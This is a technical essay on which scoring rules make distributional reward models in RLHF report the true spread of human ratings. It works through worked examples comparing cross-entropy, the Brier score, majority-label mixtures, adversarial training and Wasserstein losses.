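# Which scoring rules make reward models report honest distributions over human judgments

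## What an honest report of human ratings is, and how a loss can reward one

A reward model estimates how people would judge a language model's response. Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides this method into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. Lambert describes reward models as proxy objectives because the last step uses their scores in place of human judgments. A reward model's errors about human judgment can therefore pass into the language model.

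Most reward models output a single number. In the design that *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative, a language model reads the prompt and response together, and a linear layer converts its final internal representation into one score. Generative reward models, often called judges, write out a judgment as text instead. They also generally end in one verdict, as Wang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Diffusion Reward Models*.

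### Why people rate the same response differently

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they had every rater's individual judgment. In HelpSteer2, three to five people independently score each response's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four people compare two responses to the same prompt. Raters disagreed about which of two responses was better in 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs and about 39% of the MultiPref pairs, even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference.

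Most of this disagreement was not rater error. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and mistakes in the responses in 14% and 24%. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response had 356 words and the other had 53, so two raters could choose differently without misreading anything.

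Some variation is still chance. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation. Older statistical methods, such as Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, estimate one correct label by treating people's labels as noisy readings of it. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead makes the whole distribution of human judgments the prediction target. The older approach makes sense where a correct answer exists, but much less so for the necklace.

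A single score loses this information. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models could pick out the response pairs that strongly divided raters, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5. On HelpSteer2, their single-score models reached 0.48 to 0.49. A model that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, though it chose the response that raters preferred slightly less often (66% of the time, against 67% to 68% for the single-score models). So the distribution carried some information about division that the scores did not, but 0.65 is far from reliable detection.

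That last model is a distributional reward model, which outputs a probability for each possible human rating of a response to a prompt. A judge that does the same also counts as one. Other designs describe the distribution less directly. Wang and colleagues list models that output the mean and variance of a bell curve and models that output a fixed grid of quantiles. Their own model draws random samples of the reward. *Z-Reward* (2026) applies the idea to images, predicting score distributions on the grounds that single scores can compress subjective preferences too far.

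### A response that splits its raters

Suppose that a large population of raters could all rate one response on a five-point scale, and that they would divide as follows.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (p) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Cumulative probability (F) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1 |

The shares p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40) are the *true distribution*. The cumulative probability F of a rating is the share of raters who would give that rating or a lower one. A distributional reward model outputs a *report*, q, which is also a distribution over the five ratings. The report is *honest* if q equals p. This definition does not involve intent.

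The mean of this distribution is 3.25, the median is 4 and the mode, the most common rating, is 5. Each is a reasonable summary, but none shows how the ratings are spread. The whole rating nearest to the mean is 3, which only one rater in twenty would give. If three quarters of raters would give another response a 3 and the rest would give it a 4, its mean is also 3.25, so a reward model that predicts only the mean cannot distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one.

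Adding the variance helps only partly. If p is reversed, so that 40% give a 1 and 30% give a 5, the majority moves from high ratings to low ones but the variance stays at 2.99. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives a yes-or-no example, in which items that 20% and 80% of people would label positive have the same variance but opposite distributions. For graded ratings, *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) proposes a separate index of how far raters split into opposing groups, because variance alone can miss this. Such splits are common. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of responses had individual helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, and 24% had both low and high ratings.

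Using the mean also assumes that the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2, which nobody has established. Ratings are an *ordinal outcome*, meaning that their categories have an order but no known distances between them. Relabelling the top rating as 10 would change the mean to 5.25 without changing anyone's opinion. The cumulative probabilities would stay the same because they depend only on the order.

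In practice nobody observes p. A dataset contains only the *histogram*, h, which gives the share of each rating among the few people who rated the response. With five raters, every share is a multiple of 0.2, so h cannot equal p; the smallest panel that could reproduce p exactly has twenty people. With three raters drawn at random, the chance that none of them gives a 1 or a 2 is 0.6³, or about 22%, and the response would then look uncontroversial. The true distribution also depends on the population and the task. Different raters, or the same raters with different instructions, would give a different p, and a report can be honest about only one of them.

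### How a penalty can reward the wrong answer

Training adjusts a model to lower a loss. Statisticians call a loss a *scoring rule* when it penalizes a reported distribution based on the observed outcome. Much of the theory comes from weather forecasting, where the same problem arose earlier. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that a forecaster who knows the scoring system may start "playing the system" and forecast something other than what he thinks will happen.

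Suppose raters answer yes or no when asked whether a response is helpful, and 70% would say yes. A model reports a probability r of yes. One randomly chosen rater then answers, and we write the answer as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Take the absolute error first, the distance between r and the answer. With probability 0.7 the answer is yes and the penalty is 1 − r; with probability 0.3 it is no and the penalty is r. The *expected penalty*, the average over the answers that raters would give, is

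0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r.

The expected penalty falls steadily as r rises, so it is lowest at the top of the range, r = 1, where it is 0.30. The honest report, r = 0.7, has an expected penalty of 0.42. A model that minimises absolute error will therefore report that everybody says yes.

Squaring the error changes the result:

0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r² = r² − 1.4r + 0.7 = (r − 0.7)² + 0.21.

The derivative, 2r − 1.4, is zero at r = 0.7, and the completed square shows that this is the only minimum. The honest report now has an expected penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for the report of certainty. The 0.21 comes from the raters' disagreement, so no report can remove it, while (r − 0.7)² is the extra penalty for a dishonest report. A high loss on a response may therefore mean only that people are divided about it.

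Squared error used this way is called the Brier score. Brier's original version adds the squared errors over all the categories, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and gives twice the figures above when there are two outcomes. He illustrated it with ten forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart gets the best score, 0.42, by giving rain a probability of 0.3 every time. Giving 0.2 every time results in a worse score of 0.44.

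Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, give a condition that shows why the two penalties part company. Write S₁(r) for the penalty when the answer is yes, S₀(r) for the penalty when it is no, and p for the true share of yes. If the expected penalty is to reach its minimum at r = p, for a p strictly between 0 and 1, its slope there must be zero, which requires

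S₀′(p) / S₁′(p) = −p / (1 − p).

For the Brier score, the left-hand side equals this ratio at every p. For absolute error, it is always −1, so the condition holds only at p = 0.5. Even there, every report from 0 to 1 has the same expected penalty. For any other p between 0 and 1, the best report is 0 or 1. Wilson (2008) remarks in *Another look at proper scoring rules for probability forecasts* that such linear scores are appealingly simple. This may be part of the danger, since nothing about the formula looks wrong.

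### Proper and strictly proper

The general definition replaces the yes-or-no question with any set of outcomes. Write S(q, k) for the penalty on report q when a rater gives rating k. If the true distribution is p, the expected penalty is

S(q, p) = p₁S(q, 1) + p₂S(q, 2) + … + p₅S(q, 5).

A scoring rule is *proper* if S(p, p) ≤ S(q, p) for every report q and every true distribution p. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when q = p. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses this convention, in which lower scores are better. Other writers treat scores as rewards and reverse the inequality.

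The requirement covers "every true distribution" because a loss can reward honest reports when all raters agree and still fail wherever they differ, which is where a distribution is meant to help. Absolute error, for example, yields an honest report when all raters agree, because the best report and the truth are then both 0 or both 1.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 technical report; journal version 2007) gives the zero-one score as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. As a penalty, it is 1 if the observed rating differs from the report's most probable rating, and 0 otherwise. In the five-point example, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.60, and no report does better. But (0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19, 0.24) also has 0.60, and so does a report that puts all the probability on 5. The model can therefore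 output almost any distribution that peaks at the right rating without raising its expected penalty.

On a five-point scale, the linear penalty is one minus the probability that the report gave to the observed rating. Its expected value is 0.715 for the honest report and 0.60 for the report that puts everything on 5. Minimizing the penalty therefore produces a report that leaves out the 30% of raters who would give a 1, along with everyone else outside the largest group. The expected Brier score is also 0.715 for the honest report, but it is 1.20 for the report that puts everything on 5.

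Waghmare and Ziegel credit Brier with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery trace the general idea back to I. J. Good in 1952. Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein wrote in 1967 about "hedging", which Jolliffe and Stephenson define as issuing a forecast that differs from one's belief. The term "proper" apparently comes from a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy. In 1969 Epstein published a score for ordered categories, now called the ranked probability score, which penalises probability more heavily the further it lies from the observed category. McCarthy had dealt with finite lists of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery later characterised proper scoring rules for outcomes of a very general kind.

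### From forecasters to trained models

The mathematics of honest forecasting applies to a reward model even though the model has no private belief to conceal. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, point out that the same inequality applies when q is a model's output and p is the distribution that generates the data. Ratings suit the theory better than weather does in one respect, because the share of a rater population that would give a response a 5 is a fact about those people, which we can estimate more accurately by surveying more of them. Jolliffe and Stephenson warn that the probability of an event tomorrow belongs to a particular forecaster and that calling it the true probability is misleading.

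Training also averages the loss over many responses, often with only a few ratings for each. Waghmare and Ziegel give a theorem that covers this case. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the average loss over all inputs is lowest only when the model outputs, for essentially every input, that input's distribution of outcomes. In principle, then, one rating per response is enough if there are enough responses and the model can generalize across them.

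For any training loss, we need to know what it scores, which report has the lowest expected loss, and whether any other report does equally well. The calculations above all score one rating at a time. A loss can instead compare the report with a whole histogram. The expectation is then over the histograms that a small panel might produce, which can change which report has the lowest expected loss. Or the data may contain only comparisons between two responses. If everyone prefers response A to response B, that is equally consistent with everyone rating A 5 and B 4 or everyone rating A 2 and B 1.

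Finding the best report requires calculating the expected loss, as with 0.7 − 0.4r above, because the loss formula alone doesn't reliably show which report is best. Whether the best report is unique needs a separate check, and a unique best report isn't necessarily honest. In the yes-or-no example, absolute error has a unique best report, but it isn't the honest one. Under the zero-one score, the honest report ties for best with every other report above 0.5.

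Propriety concerns the optimal report, and a trained model may be far from it. With little data, a strictly proper score favours the histogram of the observed ratings. If three raters gave a response 5, 5 and 1, the report with the lowest average penalty on those ratings is (1/3, 0, 0, 0, 2/3), which a model large enough to memorise its training data can reach. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different proper scores have the same optimum but push estimates in different directions when samples are finite.

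The form of the model can also rule out the honest report. Suppose a model can only output distributions shaped like the number of heads in four tosses of a biased coin, with ratings 1 to 5 standing for zero to four heads. Suppose also that we train it on unlimited ratings from the example population with cross-entropy, a strictly proper score equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the observed rating. The best-fitting coin matches the population's mean rating of 3.25, which gives a report of about (0.04, 0.19, 0.36, 0.31, 0.10). The most probable rating in this report is 3, which the fewest people would give. Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to reward models that output a bell curve, which always has a single peak.

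So a strictly proper loss does not guarantee an honest report, and only a comparison with people's actual ratings can show how close a model has come. One such comparison checks calibration, which is how well reported probabilities match observed frequencies over many cases. With an improper loss, however, better training does not make the report honest. Under absolute error, more data and a more flexible model bring the report in the yes-or-no example closer to 100%.

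## Cross-entropy in a judge trained on rating histograms

Before a language model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (the unit of text it produces). The probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5", rescaled to sum to one, can therefore serve as its reported distribution. Without further training, this distribution is usually too confident. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models to make these probabilities match histograms of human judgments. Their paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

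The judge's loss starts from cross-entropy, which rewards the honest report. It adds a second term that favors the majority's label, and the training target is a deliberately altered histogram. Both have practical reasons, and both change which report has the lowest expected loss.

### Why cross-entropy is strictly proper

When a rater gives rating k, cross-entropy charges the report −ln qₖ, using natural logarithms. Averaged over the rater population, the penalty is

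−Σ pₖ ln qₖ = H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the *entropy* of the true distribution and KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of the report from it. The entropy does not depend on the report, so only the divergence can be reduced.

The proof that the divergence is lowest at q = p uses the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the ratings that somebody gives,

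−KL(p‖q) = Σ pₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ) ≤ Σ (qₖ − pₖ) ≤ 0.

The divergence is therefore never negative. It is zero only if qₖ = pₖ for each of these ratings, which leaves no probability for any others. In the five-point example, the honest report has an expected penalty of 1.392, which is all entropy. A report of 20% for every rating has an expected penalty of 1.609, so its divergence is 0.217.

*Proper local scoring rules* (2011) splits every proper score into an entropy and a divergence in this way. For the Brier score in the yes-or-no example, the entropy was 0.21 and the divergence was (r − 0.7)².

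KL(p‖q) and the reversed divergence, KL(q‖p), are both lowest when the report q equals the rating distribution p. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, state that the reversed divergence would be lowest for a report that puts everything on the most common label. But in their example, p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), that report has a reversed divergence of 0.51, while the honest report has zero. The reversed form can favor a single peak when the model cannot output p. It also works badly for small panels, because it is infinite whenever the report gives any probability to a rating that nobody on the panel gave.

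### Individual ratings and histograms give the same gradient

Take again three raters who give a response 5, 5 and 1. Their average penalty is

−(ln q₅ + ln q₅ + ln q₁)/3 = −(⅔ ln q₅ + ⅓ ln q₁),

which is exactly the cross-entropy to their histogram, (⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅔). Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so a developer who trains on the ratings one at a time and a developer who trains on the histogram are minimizing the same function. In a model that turns a raw score for each rating into probabilities in the usual way (a softmax), the gradient for each raw score is qₖ − hₖ in both cases. The only thing to watch is weighting. If one response has three raters and another has five, pooling all the ratings counts the second response more heavily, whereas averaging within each response first does not.

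Linearity also makes it possible to train the judge without observing p. The average histogram over all the panels that might have rated a response is p, so the average cross-entropy to the histogram is the cross-entropy to p, whatever the panel size. Small panels make training noisier but don't change the best report. Chen and colleagues write their main term as the KL divergence to the histogram, which is the cross-entropy minus the histogram's entropy. That entropy is fixed for each response, so the gradient is again unchanged.

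### Only the observed rating counts

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the report gives to the observed rating, not on how it divides the rest. Statisticians call such a score local. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) cites a 1979 result by Bernardo that, with more than two outcomes, the log score is essentially the only proper local score. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) gives the same result for categories such as ratings.

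If a rater gives a 5, the reports (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45, 0.40) and (0.45, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.40) receive the same cross-entropy penalty because both assign 0.40 to that rating, although the first puts most of its remaining probability on the neighboring rating. Some designers of reward models object to this and use losses that take the order of the ratings into account, but cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule even though it ignores that order.

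The logarithm also heavily penalizes very small probabilities on labels that raters chose. If 20% of raters choose a label and the judge gives it a probability of one in a million, that label alone adds 0.2 × ln(200,000), or about 2.4, to the divergence. Chen and colleagues often found divergences of 2 or more in models they had not trained, and these can come from a few labels to which the model gave almost no probability.

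### The pull of the majority label

Chen and colleagues mix the divergence with ordinary cross-entropy to a single label, the most frequent one in the histogram:

α · KL(h‖q) + (1 − α) · CE(m, q),

where m is a distribution that puts all its probability on the majority label, CE(m, q) is the cross-entropy of the report to it, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. They compare this to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns both from a larger model's probabilities and from the correct labels. Their stated reason for the second term is stability, because a definite label gives training a more direct signal.

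Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms of the loss combine, apart from a constant, into a single cross-entropy to the mixture αh + (1 − α)m. The proof above shows that this mixture is the unique best report. Chen and colleagues do not derive this result, but it follows directly from their formula. If the histogram is exact, so that h = p, then α = 0.8 gives the following report in the running example.

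| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Best report at α = 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.52 |

Every rating except the most common one loses a fifth of its share. A rating that 40% of people would give now appears to have majority support, and the median moves from 4 to 5. The divergence from the truth is only about 0.03, so even a small divergence can come with a change that matters to someone reading the report. The loss is no longer proper, because its unique best report is honest only when all raters agree or when the leading ratings are exactly tied and the tie is broken evenly.

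The distortion is milder with small panels because a panel's majority label is random. With one rater per response, the majority label is that rater's rating, so its average over many panels is p and the mixture is honest. If ties are broken at random, the best report for rating 5 in the example is about 41% with three raters, 42% with five and 50% with a hundred, approaching 52% as the panel grows. These figures are also derived from the loss. Collecting more ratings per response therefore moves the optimal report further from the truth, when it should bring it closer.

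### Training against a worst-case histogram

Chen and colleagues' other addition is meant to keep the model from fitting sampling noise in small panels. Before each update, an adversary searches within a distance ε of the histogram h for the distribution h′ that maximizes KL(h′‖q), and the model then learns to lower the loss against h′.

A case with two categories shows what this objective rewards. Suppose that 20% of raters choose A and the adversary can move that share by 20 points either way, so anywhere from 0 to 40%. Write r for the reported probability of A. The divergence is convex in the adversary's choice, so the worst case lies at one end of the range. At 0 the divergence is −ln(1 − r), which rises with r. At 40% it is

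0.4 ln(0.4/r) + 0.6 ln(0.6/(1 − r)),

which falls until r reaches 0.4. The larger of the two is therefore lowest where they are equal. Solving for r gives

r/(1 − r) = exp(−H/0.4) ≈ 0.186,

where H ≈ 0.673 is the entropy of a 40–60 split. The best report is r ≈ 0.157, or about 16%. An honest report of 20% has a worst-case divergence of 0.223, compared with 0.171 for the report of 16%. This too is a derivation, not a measurement. Adding the majority-label term at α = 0.8 does not move the answer further, because it adds the same amount at both ends.

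In the published method, ε is a Euclidean distance, and the largest value tried, 0.25, lets a two-category share move by about 18 points. At that value, the best report is about 17% for a 20% share, and about 7% instead of zero for a panel that unanimously rejected A. Reporting 7% is sensible when the panel is small, since five people agreeing is weak evidence that everybody would.

The result also depends on measuring the worst case by divergence. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* analyzes the same kind of contest using the log score instead, where the best report is the highest-entropy distribution in the allowed set, which would be 40% in the example. Whether the loss subtracts the histogram's entropy makes no difference in ordinary training, but it matters here because the adversary can change that entropy.

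It is uncertain how closely the trained models follow this optimum. The adversary's search starts at the histogram and takes five steps up the gradient. If the report already equals the histogram, the gradient is the same for every category, and the requirement that probabilities sum to one cancels each step. The search then finds no worse distribution, even though some exist within the radius.

### What the experiments found

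Chen and colleagues used four datasets. In SNLI and MNLI, five annotators say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither; the experiments used 10,000 examples from each. SummEval contains 1-to-5 ratings of news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance; the experiments used 5,104 cases. In MT-Bench, at least one person compares two models' answers and chooses A, B or a tie. The researchers trained on four fifths of each dataset and tested on the rest.

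The baselines were the same models before training and after "single-point" training, which uses cross-entropy against only the majority label. Each cell below gives the average divergence from the human histograms, then the accuracy, which is how often the judge's most probable label matched the most common human label.

| Dataset and model | Untrained | Majority label | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
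| SNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.08 / 83.1% | 0.72 / 92.6% | 0.31 / 93.0% |
| SNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 / 64.9% | 0.75 / 91.7% | 0.32 / 91.8% |
| MNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.77 / 83.5% | 0.74 / 89.2% | 0.23 / 89.0% |
| MNLI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 / 70.5% | 0.66 / 89.2% | 0.26 / 89.2% |
| SummEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.94 / 22.7% | 0.74 / 45.8% | 0.52 / 46.6% |
| SummEval, Llama 3.1 8B | 3.60 / 29.5% | 0.59 / 45.9% | 0.51 / 47.8% |
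| MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B | 3.36 / 62.0% | 0.83 / 63.0% | 0.68 / 63.6% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 53.4% | 0.82 / 61.4% | 0.72 / 63.6% |

GPT-4o, tested without training, had divergences from 1.16 on MNLI to 2.82 on SummEval, so size alone did not solve the problem. The full loss gave lower divergence than majority-label training in all eight comparisons, while accuracy hardly changed. The abstract of the conference version accordingly describes accuracy as "competitive", where the earlier version had described it as improved. Accuracy could not have shown much in any case, because it is the zero-one score and measures only whether the judge identified the most common human judgment.

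Divergence is a fair test of honesty here because, by the linearity argument, its average over held-out histograms is lowest for the honest report, although even that report would not reach zero divergence against panels of five. The quality of the histograms is less certain. Lyu, Do and Pergola reimplemented Chen and colleagues' method as a comparison for their own in *Human-Residual Steering* (2026), but kept only SummEval's expert ratings. The five crowdworkers' ratings were identical copies in 807 of 1,600 records, and their averages were almost unrelated to the experts'. Chen and colleagues describe SummEval as containing both expert and crowdworker ratings.

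### Does the gain make up for the shifted optimum?

Chen and colleagues removed each part of the loss in turn and measured the divergence again.

| Loss | Qwen, MNLI | Qwen, SummEval | Llama, MNLI | Llama, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Without the adversary | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Without the majority label | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Without divergence from the histogram | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

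Most of the benefit clearly comes from the histogram. Without it, the divergence returns to about the level of majority-label training or slightly above. Removing the adversary raises the divergence by 0.02 to 0.12, and removing the majority label raises it by up to 0.07. These divergences were measured on held-out data, so they already include any harm from the shifted optimum. The adversary and the majority label therefore produced a net reduction in average divergence in these experiments.

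Tests on Qwen across a range of settings support the same conclusion. Divergence fell on all four datasets as α rose from 0 to about 0.8, then increased noticeably as α went from 0.8 to 1. Larger values of ε generally helped, with diminishing returns. Training on pure divergence has the right optimum, but the model may not get near it in two passes through a few thousand examples, which is a reasonable argument for accepting some bias.

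I still put limited weight on the smaller differences. Chen and colleagues give one figure per setting, with no measure of variation between training runs. For Qwen on MNLI without the adversary, they report 0.25 in one table and 0.27 in another, a difference as large as the adversary's apparent benefit there. They also don't describe any separate validation data, so the test results may have influenced their choice of α and ε.

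A simpler experiment gives the stability argument less support. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on top of frozen models, using cross-entropy against either the histogram or the majority label, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Training on the histogram alone reduced divergence on all three of their datasets, by 13% for sentence pairs with 100 annotators each, 16% for judgments of politeness and 32% for ambiguous images. (Their abstract gives 32% as the average, but their table shows that reduction only for the images.) The classifiers trained on majority labels began to overfit sooner. A majority label is evidently not always the more stable target, but this does not refute Chen and colleagues, because fine-tuning a whole language model may well be less stable than training a small classifier.

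The adversary's benefit is clearest on MT-Bench. With Qwen, the loss without the adversary reached 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 from majority labels alone, while the full loss reached 0.675. Where only one person judged a pair, the histogram and the majority label are identical, so the first two losses are the same. The adversary probably helps by discouraging certainty based on so little evidence. It does less for what Chen and colleagues call robustness. When they added random changes of up to 0.25 to SummEval's test histograms, divergence rose by 0.087 with the adversary and 0.096 without it, though it was lower with the adversary at every level of noise.

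None of these averages separates responses that divide people from responses that don't. A judge could improve its average by becoming less certain on easy cases while still overstating the majority on contested ones. The mixture αp + (1 − α)m predicts this overstatement. The majority label is also least reliable on contested cases. Lyu and colleagues cite a re-annotation of selected SNLI and MNLI examples by 100 people each, which changed the original majority label for 25% of the SNLI examples and 32% of the MNLI examples.

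More data would also change the balance. Sampling noise shrinks with larger panels and more rated responses, so the additions have less to correct. The bias from the majority label grows with panel size. When the true share of the top rating is 40%, the reported share rises from 42% with five raters to about 50% with a hundred. The experiments support α = 0.8 for training sets like these, but with many raters per response, a developer who wants honest reports has good reason to set α to 1 and ε to 0, which leaves plain cross-entropy to the histogram.

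## Optimal transport in the Distributional Preference Reward Model

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the ratings, so it penalizes a prediction one rating away from the target as much as a prediction several ratings away. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* with a loss based on *optimal transport*, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, for the predicted distribution to match the target. Their Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) was an early and influential proposal for using whole distributions of opinion in RLHF.

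Whether an optimal transport loss rewards honest reports depends on the target. The honest report has a loss of zero when the target is the exact distribution of opinion in the population. But if the target is one person's rating at a time, the best report puts all its probability on the median rating, however divided people are.

### Six categories and the cost of moving between them

In DPRM, each person judges whether a response is helpful, neutral or not helpful, and whether it is harmless or harmful. The answers combine into six categories, each with a fixed reward.

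| Category | Reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful, harmless | 1 |
| Neutral, harmless | 0.5 |
| Not helpful, harmless | −1 |
| Helpful, harmful | −1 |
| Neutral, harmful | −1.5 |
| Not helpful, harmful | −3 |

The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that gives a probability for each category. Li and colleagues set the cost of moving probability between two categories equal to the difference between their rewards. The loss is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

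loss = min Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|,

where rᵢ is the reward for category i and Tᵢⱼ is the probability that the plan moves from category i to category j. The plan must start from the predicted distribution and end at the target. Moving 10% of the probability from "helpful, harmless" to "neutral, harmless" costs 0.05, and moving it to "not helpful, harmful" costs 0.40.

Because the rewards lie on a line, the optimal transport loss has a simple form. Once the categories are sorted by reward, each gap between neighboring rewards contributes its width times the absolute difference between the predicted and target cumulative probabilities at that gap. The loss is the sum of these contributions, which is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and target distributions of reward.

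Li and colleagues test an "optimal transport" loss and a "Wasserstein" loss as separate methods. They describe the Wasserstein distance as the special case of optimal transport in which the costs are a distance raised to some power, but the costs in their optimal transport loss also fit that description. They do not give the costs for the Wasserstein loss, so it is unclear how the two losses differ.

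In the reinforcement learning step, DPRM multiplies each probability by its reward and adds up the results. The language model is trained only on this expected reward and the usual penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

### The argument against cross-entropy

Li and colleagues give an example in which 90% of people find a response helpful and harmless and 10% find it neutral and harmless. Two predictions get the 90% right. The first puts the remaining 10% on "not helpful, harmless", and the second puts it on "not helpful, harmful". The second prediction is worse, but cross-entropy is the same for both.

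Cross-entropy is the same for both predictions because it is infinite for both, the largest possible penalty. Each prediction gives zero probability to "neutral, harmless", which 10% of people chose, and −ln 0 is infinite.

The point holds if both predictions instead leave 1% on "neutral, harmless" and misplace only 9%. Cross-entropy is then 0.555 for both, compared with 0.325 for the honest report, while the transport loss is 0.135 for the milder mistake and 0.315 for the worse one.

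A lemma in the same paper generalizes the example. According to the lemma, moving a small amount of probability ε from one category of the target distribution to another gives the same cross-entropy whichever category receives it. But adding ε to a category with true share s lowers cross-entropy by s ln(1 + ε/s), which increases with s. The cross-entropies are therefore equal only if the possible receiving categories have equal true shares. Li and colleagues' example meets this condition because both shares are zero, but the lemma does not include it.

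In the running example, p = (0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.40), moving five percentage points of the prediction from rating 5 to rating 3 raises cross-entropy by 0.019, while moving them to rating 1 raises it by only 0.007. The increase is smaller for the longer move because more people gave a 1 than a 3. If each step on the scale counts as one, the optimal transport distance is 0.10 for the move to rating 3 and 0.20 for the move to rating 1.

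Li and colleagues are therefore right that cross-entropy does not take distance into account. The best report is honest anyway, but ignoring distance can affect the mistakes of a model that falls short of it. Their choice of costs also keeps the error in the expected reward from exceeding the transport loss, an advantage they do not mention. This is because moving probability between two categories changes the expected reward by no more than the cost of the move. If the loss against the true distribution is 0.1, the reward used in reinforcement learning is within 0.1 of the correct value.

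### Why a single rating rewards the median

Many datasets have only one rating per response, and a developer may also train on ratings one at a time. There is then only one possible transport plan, because all the probability has to move to the observed rating. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (2015) uses this fact to show that the loss becomes a simple sum. On the five-point scale, the penalty when a rater gives rating k is Σ qᵢ|i − k|. Averaged over the rater population, it is

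Σ qᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ = Σₖ pₖ|i − k|.

Here cᵢ is the expected distance from rating i to the rating of a randomly chosen person. The last row below uses squared distances instead.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters (p) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Expected distance (c) | 2.25 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.55 | 1.75 |
| Expected squared distance | 8.05 | 4.55 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 6.05 |

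The expected loss is linear in the report because it is an average of the five values of c, weighted by the reported probabilities. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so the report with the lowest expected loss puts all its probability on 4. Its expected loss is 1.55, compared with 1.875 for the honest report. A model that minimizes this loss will report that everyone gives the response a 4, when only 15% of people would.

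The best rating is always a median. Moving the whole report from rating i to rating i + 1 puts it one step closer to everyone who gave a rating above i and one step further from everyone else. The expected loss therefore changes by 2Fᵢ − 1, where Fᵢ is the cumulative probability of rating i. In the example, the changes are −0.4, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.2, so the loss falls over the first three moves, which reach the median, and rises on the fourth. *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021) proves the corresponding result for image generators and similar models when training compares one generated sample with one real sample. With only two ratings, the loss is the absolute error from the yes-or-no example, and the median is the majority answer.

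Squaring the distances between ratings does not make honest reporting optimal, because the loss is still linear in q. The Brier score does so for yes-or-no judgments because it squares the error in probability. With squared distances, the loss is lowest when the report puts all the probability on 3, the rating nearest the mean, even though only 5% of people chose it. That report has a loss of 3.05, compared with 5.975 for the honest report.

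In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) proved a more general result. For any sample size, there are distributions with real variation for which the best report under the Wasserstein loss is complete certainty. They also linked the problem to forecasting theory by noting that a distance is a proper scoring rule if its gradients are correct on average when computed from samples, a condition the Wasserstein distance does not meet.

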